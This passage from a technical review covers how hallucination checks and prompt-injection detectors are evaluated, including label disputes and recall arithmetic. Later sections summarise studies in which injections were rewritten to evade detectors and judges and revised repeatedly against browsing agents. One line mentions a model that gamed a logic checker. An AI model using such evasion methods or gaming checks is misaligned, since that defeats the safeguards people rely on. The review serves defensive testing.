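GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the original FaithBench study. Its score probably rose to 62.5% at least partly because Tamber and colleagues left out the summaries that reviewers had labelled as grey-area cases.

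They also introduced FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge other summaries of the same article along with the reviewers' labels. With o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from 2025, as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench. It caught 81% of the bad summaries and flagged 13% of the good ones. But the judge saw nine labelled summaries of each article, which would often have revealed the mistakes models tend to make on that article. This suits Tamber and colleagues, who want to rank new models on a fixed set of articles. Developers of a support bot that answers questions about new documents would have no such labels, so they shouldn't expect a balanced accuracy of 84%.

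Small detectors have also improved. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 sets of faithfulness tests.

Recall on individual sentences can be much lower than these accuracies suggest. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries, some of which were written by GPT-5. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

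| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 7% |
| Lynx 70B | 41% | 6% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 28% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek-V3 may be less capable than GPT-5 or just more reluctant to flag a sentence. One recall and one false-positive rate per model aren't enough to tell which. All five models are from 2025 or earlier.

### Sixteen methods on seventeen datasets

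*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on tasks ranging from answering questions to writing code. Four small open models produced the answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers using reference answers, so some labels may be wrong. The table gives AUROC for several methods on two of the models.

| Method | Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Questions, Qwen3-8B | RAGTruth, Llama-3.1-8B | RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B |
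|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its own confidence | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.713 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.513 | 0.612 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.708 | 0.690 |
| SAPLMA, a probe | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.780 | 0.734 |
| PRISM, a probe | 0.820 | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.603 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. It needs only one answer, yet it did better than semantic entropy in all four columns. PRISM had the highest AUROC on Llama's RAGTruth answers and the lowest on Qwen's, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

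None of the more than 500 AUROC values in the main results is below 0.5. Several methods scored close to 0.5, and a method with no skill should fall below it about half the time. Li and colleagues may have reversed a method's scores wherever those scores ranked the answers backwards. A developer couldn't do this without labelled answers, so the weakest methods may be less useful than their AUROC values suggest.

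The probes also had an advantage. Li and colleagues split each dataset into training and test parts, so a probe that needed labelled examples could be trained on the same dataset it was tested on.

### Detectors that had learned the type of task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined methods of this kind on RAGTruth, a dataset whose three tasks are answering questions, summarising, and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B made errors in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries.

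Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. The rule does not use the answer's content, but its AUROC was close to those of three published methods based on internal states.

| Method | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| SEP | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, two versions | 0.733 and 0.746 |

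When a test combines several tasks, many of the pairs that AUROC compares have a bad answer from one task and a good answer from another. A detector can rank many of these pairs correctly just by recognising the task. On single tasks, the first version of ReDeEP had AUROCs of 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for business descriptions, which is worse than guessing. A simple probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from Llama's internal states, so this information was available to the detectors.

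The detectors fell to near chance on SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.516 on SQuAD and SAPLMA had 0.552. A simple linear probe fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on SQuAD. The same type of probe had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 within single RAGTruth tasks, so it had learned something beyond the type of task, but that didn't carry over to SQuAD either.

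A tester can look for this problem by reporting results for each task separately and comparing the detector with a rule that uses only the task. Li and colleagues' main results combine the RAGTruth answers into one figure, so the same problem could affect them.

### Why reviewers disagree

Many apparent errors by hallucination checks are problems with the labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge 1,749 cases from 14 benchmarks. They selected 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and gave apparently sound reasons. On inspection, the model was wrong in 68 of these, the label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

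Wrong and ambiguous labels made up about 16% of the collection, enough to change the ranking of detectors. MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases. But they had looked for mistakes only where a language model's answer differed from the label, so every correction moved a label towards a model's answer. They therefore left the four models used to find mistakes out of the ranking, though related models remained and may have benefited.

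Some disputes are about how much outside knowledge a reader may use. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. The article supports this only for a reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues class such sentences as Out-Dependent and require reviewers to cite a reliable outside source for each one. About 8% of the sentences were Out-Dependent, 14% were unfaithful, and fewer than 1% had ambiguous wording. A written rule about outside knowledge could therefore settle most of the disputes in this set.

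Even specialists may not follow such a rule consistently. FaithBench has a "benign" label for information that is missing from the source but acceptable to a reader. One article mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize without giving the date, and the summary supplied 2014. All the reviewers labelled this as consistent with the article, although it depends on outside knowledge. Agreement between reviewers was as low as chance in the first round and rose sharply after they discussed their labels. A report should therefore state whether its agreement figure was measured before or after discussion.

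Reviewers also miss errors. Yu and colleagues describe a revision of 408 RAGTruth answers that raised the number of labelled errors from 86 to 865. If a detector had found one of the missed errors, the old labels would have counted that as a false alarm.

### What a benchmark needs

Chen and colleagues list seven requirements for a hallucination benchmark. The test should contain errors that models made unprompted, with labels that people have checked. It should cover several models and subjects, and include long sources, claims that contradict the source, and claims that the source doesn't mention. The training data should contain realistic labelling mistakes so that developers can see how these affect their detectors. They found no earlier benchmark that met all seven requirements.

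At first, two reviewers labelled each sentence in TRIVIA+. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, followed by another two if there was still no clear majority. For the rest of the data, the least reliable reviewers were removed and three of those remaining labelled each answer. After training, a single reviewer was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. Long sources were hard for the detectors. The Claude judge's F1 was 0.712 for sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 for those over 5,000.

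Chen and colleagues also measured how bad test labels affect a score. Randomly reversing 15% of the labels lowered the judge's F1 from 0.694 to 0.609. Using an LLM judge's verdicts as the labels raised the F1 of a similar judge, given three examples, from 0.692 to 0.929, because the two judges made the same mistakes.

A different judge wouldn't necessarily provide reliable labels. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5-mini's agreement with the reference labels depended heavily on its prompt. On one set of answers, it disagreed with 119 labels under one prompt (Cohen's kappa of 0.19) and 53 under another (0.65).

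### Recall when reviewers split on 20 cases

Suppose a tester has 100 answers from the shop's bot. Reviewers agree that 40 are bad and 40 are harmless, and disagree on the other 20. The detector flags 32 of the 40 bad answers, 2 of the 40 harmless ones and 5 of the 20 disputed ones.

| Treatment of the 20 disputed cases | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 32/40 = 80% | 2/40 = 5% |
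| Count them all as bad | 37/60 = 62% | 2/40 = 5% |
| Count them all as harmless | 32/40 = 80% | 7/60 = 12% |
| Majority vote: 8 bad (3 flagged), 12 harmless (2 flagged) | 35/48 = 73% | 4/52 = 8% |

The detector's verdicts are the same in every row, but its recall ranges from 62% to 80%. Other ways of labelling the 20 cases could widen the range. Recall is lowest if the 15 disputed cases that the detector let through are bad and the 5 it flagged are harmless. It is highest if the reverse is true. If the detector catches *a* of the *B* agreed bad cases and flags *d* of the *D* disputed ones, the limits are:

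lowest recall = *a* / (*B* + *D* − *d*) = 32 / 55 = 58%

highest recall = (*a* + *d*) / (*B* + *d*) = 37 / 45 = 82%

Adding more cases would narrow the confidence interval, but it wouldn't narrow this range if reviewers continued to split on a fifth of them.

How the tester treats disputed cases can also decide which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a second detector catches 30 of the 40 agreed bad answers and flags 16 of the 20 disputed ones. If the tester leaves out the disputed cases, the second detector's recall is 75% and the first's is 80%. If the tester counts them all as bad, the second's recall is 77% and the first's is 62%.

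FaithJudge's results allow the same calculation on real labels. Reviewers labelled 396 of the 750 summaries bad, 203 consistent, 84 benign and 67 questionable. The judge flagged 34 of the benign summaries and 38 of the questionable ones.

| Treatment of the 151 grey-area summaries | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as Tamber and colleagues did | 81% | 13% |
| Questionable as bad, benign as harmless | 78% | 21% |
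| Both as bad | 72% | 13% |
| Both as harmless | 81% | 28% |

The second row uses the rule from the original FaithBench study. Balanced accuracy falls from 84.0% to 78.2% under this rule, although the judge's verdicts don't change.

Leaving disputed cases out of the main recall figure is reasonable, because a miss on any remaining case is clearly an error. But it can remove many of the most evasive cases, because the slight changes of scope or certainty that make a case evasive also tend to divide reviewers. The tester should decide how to treat disputed cases before running the detector, and report how many there were and how many the detector flagged. Readers can then recalculate recall under a different rule.

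## Retesting when the attacker can respond

Nearly all the results so far come from fixed tests, in which the tester chooses the cases before running the detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the cases in response to the detector. Recall can differ greatly between the two kinds of test.

### When fixed recall is an upper bound

Suppose a detector catches 19 of 20 injections in a fixed test, for a recall of 95% and a confidence interval of about 76% to 99%. An attacker who learns which injection it missed can send only that one. Most trained classifiers give the same text the same score on every run, so recall against this attacker is zero, far below the interval.

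An attacker can choose cases that are harder than average for the detector to catch. Recall on the fixed test set is therefore an upper bound on recall against that attacker, but only if the attacker can find cases that are at least as hard to catch as those in the test and still achieve what the attacker wants.

The first condition fails if the fixed cases are harder than anything a real attacker would send, as they may be in a benchmark made only of one detector's misses. Some attackers also make little effort. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players attack each other with prompt injections, and found that players reused attacks they had received. Of these reuses, 64% were exact copies and the rest differed only in capitals or spacing. The study seems to have counted only near-exact copies as reuse, so it doesn't show how often players rewrote an attack. But a test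 full of elaborately disguised cases would understate a detector's recall against people who copy attacks.

Results on a fixed test set can also be too high because the detector has already seen the cases. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a recall of 0.999 on a set of Russian prompt injections, but warns that this is not an independent estimate because the detector was trained on part of the set.

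### What an adaptive test must declare

A recall figure from an adaptive test means little unless the report states what the attacker knew about the detector, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had and when they stopped. A report on a fixed test can describe the attacker too. Shire and Kim state that their attacker draws from six fixed types of injection, gets no feedback and never adapts, and that they fixed every threshold before the evaluation.

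Three studies from 2026 revised injections in very different ways. Biswas had a language model rewrite injections to get past two released detectors. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, rewrote injections by hand to evade single detectors in an open-source library. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, revised injections aimed at agents that browse the web.

| Study | Attacker's knowledge | Feedback | Attempts per case | Stopping rule |
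|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas | No access to the detector's internals | The detector's score | 4 | After all four, keeping the lowest score |
| Munirathinam | The detector's source code | None reported | 1 | After one version |
| Chen and colleagues | The page, the task and the agent's tools | What the agent did, and which parts of the goal remained unmet | Up to 64 | At the first success |

The number of attempts can decide which attack looks stronger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of getting harmful answers from Vicuna-7B, a small, old model. The first method beat the second by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the second only one. When both could generate five, the first trailed by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the first method's separate searches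 from five to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The stopping rule affects how to read the results. If a search stops at the first success, the tester learns that at least one version got through but not how many others would have. If the detector catches every version tried before the search ends, the case counts as resisted, though the next version might have got through. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting success both per attempt and over all attempts, how varied the attempts were, and what the tester did after an early success.

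The report also has to define what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks using less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when an LLM judge decided. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English. With many attempts per case, even a judge that rarely errs is likely to mark at least one failed attack as a success. When testing an injection detector, the tester has to decide whether an injection succeeds once it passes the detector or only if it also works on the model behind it.

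### Misses that still work

Biswas measured how often two detectors missed prompt injections before and after the injections were rewritten. The test used 91 injections, 13 from each of seven categories, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Rewriting raised the miss rate of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 from 59.3% to 98.9% and that of ProtectAI's detector from 64.8% to 86.8%.

A rewritten injection can pass a detector because it no longer contains a usable instruction, in which case the miss does no harm. Biswas therefore gave the injections to Qwen2.5-3B, a small 2024 model with no other defence, and checked whether it followed them. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates.

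| Of 91 injections | Prompt Guard 2 | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewriting | 54 | 59 |
| Missed after rewriting | 90 | 79 |
| Worked on the model before rewriting | 35 | 35 |
| Worked on the model after rewriting | 14 | 18 |
| Missed and worked after rewriting | 14 | 15 |

Rewriting made the injections harder to detect but also less effective. The share that worked fell from 0.385 to 0.154 for the versions chosen to evade Prompt Guard 2, and to 0.198 for those chosen to evade ProtectAI's detector. The share that both passed the detector and worked was 0.154 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.165 for ProtectAI's detector.

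This attacker may even have done worse than one who changed nothing. In a larger set of about 210 unaltered injections, 23% passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked on the same model, and 29% passed ProtectAI's detector and worked. The comparison is rough because the sets differ. But the rewriting program chose versions only by the detector's score, not by whether they still worked. An attacker who could see both results would keep any original that already passed and worked, so Biswas treats the one-in-six figure as a minimum.

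The loss of effectiveness varied by category. Instructions to replace words with emoji had always worked before rewriting, and afterwards 9 of the 13 still worked and got past ProtectAI's detector. In the three categories where injections had rarely worked before, none did both. A different target model might follow more or fewer of the injections, so a tester should repeat this check on the model the detector protects.

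An alteration that fools one detector can help another catch the attack. Biswas altered the larger set of injections by adding text addressed to an LLM judge built on Qwen2.5-7B. The judge missed 31 injections that it had previously caught and caught 10 that it had previously missed, which raised its miss rate from 0.708 to 0.809. The same text lowered Prompt Guard 2's miss rate from 0.557 to 0.043 and ProtectAI's from 0.681 to 0.186. A tester who reused these cases on all three detectors would wrongly conclude that two of them are robust, so an adaptive test needs a separate search for each detector.

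### From 19 of 20 to none

The attacker in Munirathinam's test knew much more. The detector compares a text with known attacks, using a published list of related words, and it caught 19 of 20 plain injections. Munirathinam, who had read the list, then rewrote each injection, and the detector caught none of the new versions.

The test was small and covered only injections that try to override a model's instructions. Munirathinam also doesn't report running the new versions on a model, so we can't tell how many would have worked. Even so, anyone can read the list, and a drop from 19 to 0 is far too large to be due to chance.

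A second detector in the library, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, went from catching 20 of 20 cases to catching none in a similar test. The full library of 34 detectors caught all 20 of those rewritten cases, and it caught 14 with its trained classifier switched off. This is encouraging, but Munirathinam had written the cases to evade one detector rather than the whole library, so this was still a fixed test for the library.

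The writing-style detector had earlier scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark of injections planted in documents, which Munirathinam discloses having built with knowledge of what the detectors measure. On 50 new documents prepared without that knowledge, the detector caught none of the 30 injections and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, for an F1 of 0.000. All 30 injections matched the tone of the surrounding text, which made them hard for this kind of detector to catch. The first benchmark was easy because its injections stood out sharply from their surroundings. Reports of a fixed test should therefore also state what the people who wrote it knew about the detector.

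### Revised attacks on browsing agents

Chen and colleagues started from injections that a deployed browsing agent had encountered, mostly on real websites. They tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The first attack used the original injection, and a program revised it after each failed attack.

| Model behind the agent | Success on first attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
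| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

These rates show how often the agents did what the attacker wanted, not how often a detector missed something. GPT-5.5 resisted the original injections best, but Sonnet 5 resisted the revised ones much better than GPT-5.5 did. Most successful attacks on Sonnet 5 affected only its answer. Attacks that had to change something else, such as a file or a message, succeeded 7.90% of the time.

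Chen and colleagues tested their own detector by placing it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that contained the original injections.

| | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, first attempt | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

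Against an attacker with 64 attempts, the detector lowered the success rate by about nine points, although a developer who knew only the 94.53% might expect it to stop nearly every attack. It raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, with unsuccessful cases counted as 64. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, partly because it flagged 6.93% of clean pages.

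Blocking a page doesn't always stop the attack either. The detector had blocked the page in 14 of the 862 successful attacks. Some of these succeeded because the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task.

Other adaptive tests have produced similar results. As Chen and colleagues note, Nasr and others showed in 2025 that a defense can withstand fixed attacks and still fail against an attacker who adapts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed its attacks on some tasks and measured them on others, so the higher figure was not due to tailoring each attack to its test task.

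Newer models resist more attacks, but how many they resist still depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks limited to 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

### Fifty attempts

Repetition alone helps an attacker, even without feedback. If a detector has a recall of *R* and the attacker makes *K* independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is:

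1 − *R*^*K* = 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

A detector with 95% recall therefore lets at least one of 50 attempts through about 92% of the time. To keep that chance to 5%, it would need about 99.9% recall.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that this formula may not fit adaptive attacks or cases of unequal difficulty. Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending a classifier the same text 50 times produces the same result each time, so the chance of getting through stays at 5%. Slightly different versions of one text also tend to succeed or fail together.

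An attacker's chance of getting through in repeated attempts also depends on whether some kinds of injection are harder to catch than others. Suppose a detector catches every injected request for a payment and 90% of injected requests for data, half of attackers want payments and half want data, and attempts are independent. Attackers who want payments never get through, while 99.5% of those who want data get through at least once in 50 attempts, so about 50% of all attackers succeed. If each attacker instead picked one of the two goals at random for every attempt, about 92% would succeed, which is the figure implied by the detector's overall recall of 95%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction between repeated attempts at one request and attempts spread over many.

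Feedback has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from failures makes later attempts better than the first. The table compares measured success rates with the rates the formula predicts from the first attempt. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model tested with a graphical interface and no added safeguards. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet row is CAISI's average over five tasks, and the last two rows are for the Gemini agent with the detector.

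| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with detector | 1.37% | 8 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with detector | 1.37% | 64 | 59% | 84% |

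The formula overestimates success in the first four rows, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others. It badly underestimates success in the last two, where a program revised the injection after each failure. Testers can't reliably predict the result of many attempts from the result of one, so they have to run many attempts.

Failed attempts can also alert the operator to the attacker. At 95% recall, 50 attempts produce about 47 alerts, and the operator may block the sender long before the fiftieth. Munirathinam's library includes a component that lowers the threshold for a sender after several of their texts score just below it. In one test, ten texts that scored 0.65 passed a threshold of 0.7, and the component then blocked a text from the same sender that scored 0.63. The component wouldn't help if the missed attacks scored close to zero, as they did for the detectors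 Biswas tested. It also wouldn't help against an attacker who downloads a public detector and tries out cases privately. A tester should therefore state whether the operator would have seen the attacker's failed attempts.

### What fixed tests are good for

Fixed tests take much less time and computation. The guarded part of the BrowseSafe++ experiment took about 17,000 attempts to cover 1,024 tasks, and each attempt required running an agent. Munirathinam reports that rerunning the library's main evaluation on six datasets takes about four minutes, so a developer could do it after every change.

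Fixed tests are also repeatable. If recall on an adaptive test is lower this month than last, the detector may have become worse or the attacker may have found better cases. On a fixed test, only the detector has changed. In Munirathinam's evaluation, adding the word-list detector raised F1 on one public dataset from 0.033 to 0.378 with no new false alarms on its 56 harmless prompts, but it raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on a second dataset of 339 harmless prompts. The first dataset alone would have shown only the improvement.

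The tester should compare the old and new versions' verdicts on each case, as well as their totals. Suppose the old version of a PII detector catches 450 of 500 leaks and the new version catches 455. The new version may catch 20 leaks that the old one missed and miss 15 that the old one caught, and all 15 may be phone numbers written as words. In that case, recall has risen by one percentage point, but an attacker can now get phone numbers past the detector with a disguise that used to fail.

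The tester can add cases that evaded the detector in an adaptive test to the fixed set, then use them to test the next update. The tester should report results on these cases separately, because the old version missed all of them. A new version that catches them may have learned only those cases, so testing whether it is harder to evade requires another adaptive search.

A fixed test set also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues classified injections found on real websites by type, position on the page and goal. They recorded 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 133 more by late September 2026. Because each injection has a date, a tester can measure recall on injections that appeared after the detector's training ended.

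### When nobody is trying to evade

None of these adaptive tests included a PII detector or a hallucination check. How far their findings apply to such detectors depends on whether anything selects for the cases the detectors miss.

PII detectors sometimes face a person who adapts to them. A user may keep asking a support bot for another customer's number in different forms, or a planted instruction may tell an agent to send data out. On 6,887 of the 38,675 attacked pages in BrowseSafe++, the attacker's goal was to extract data. If a PII detector screened the agent's outgoing messages, the attacker could revise the planted instruction after each failure. This attacker has less control than one who writes the text directly, because the model has to produce the disguised data correctly.

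A bot that leaks a number by accident doesn't try another format when the detector catches it. Recall on a representative sample of real leaks is therefore the relevant measure, and there is no reason to expect true recall to be lower than that. It may well be higher than recall on evasive cases.

Hallucination checks rarely have an attacker, but an application can still select for answers that evade the check. Suppose the shop's bot writes a new answer whenever the check flags one, up to a total of five. A customer asks about something the policy doesn't cover, and the model makes up an answer every time. If the check has a recall of 80% and its verdicts are independent, the chance that a made-up answer reaches the customer is 20% with one answer and 67% (1 − 0.8^5) with five. Training a model to satisfy a check can have a stronger effect. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a model that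 learned to satisfy a logic checker without solving the puzzles.

A tester can measure this pressure by running the whole application, including retries, and having reviewers label the answers that reach the customer. This requires no evasive cases. If the application neither retries nor trains against the check, the adaptive results for injection are weak evidence about the check. The larger uncertainty is then whether the errors planted in the test resemble the ones the model makes.
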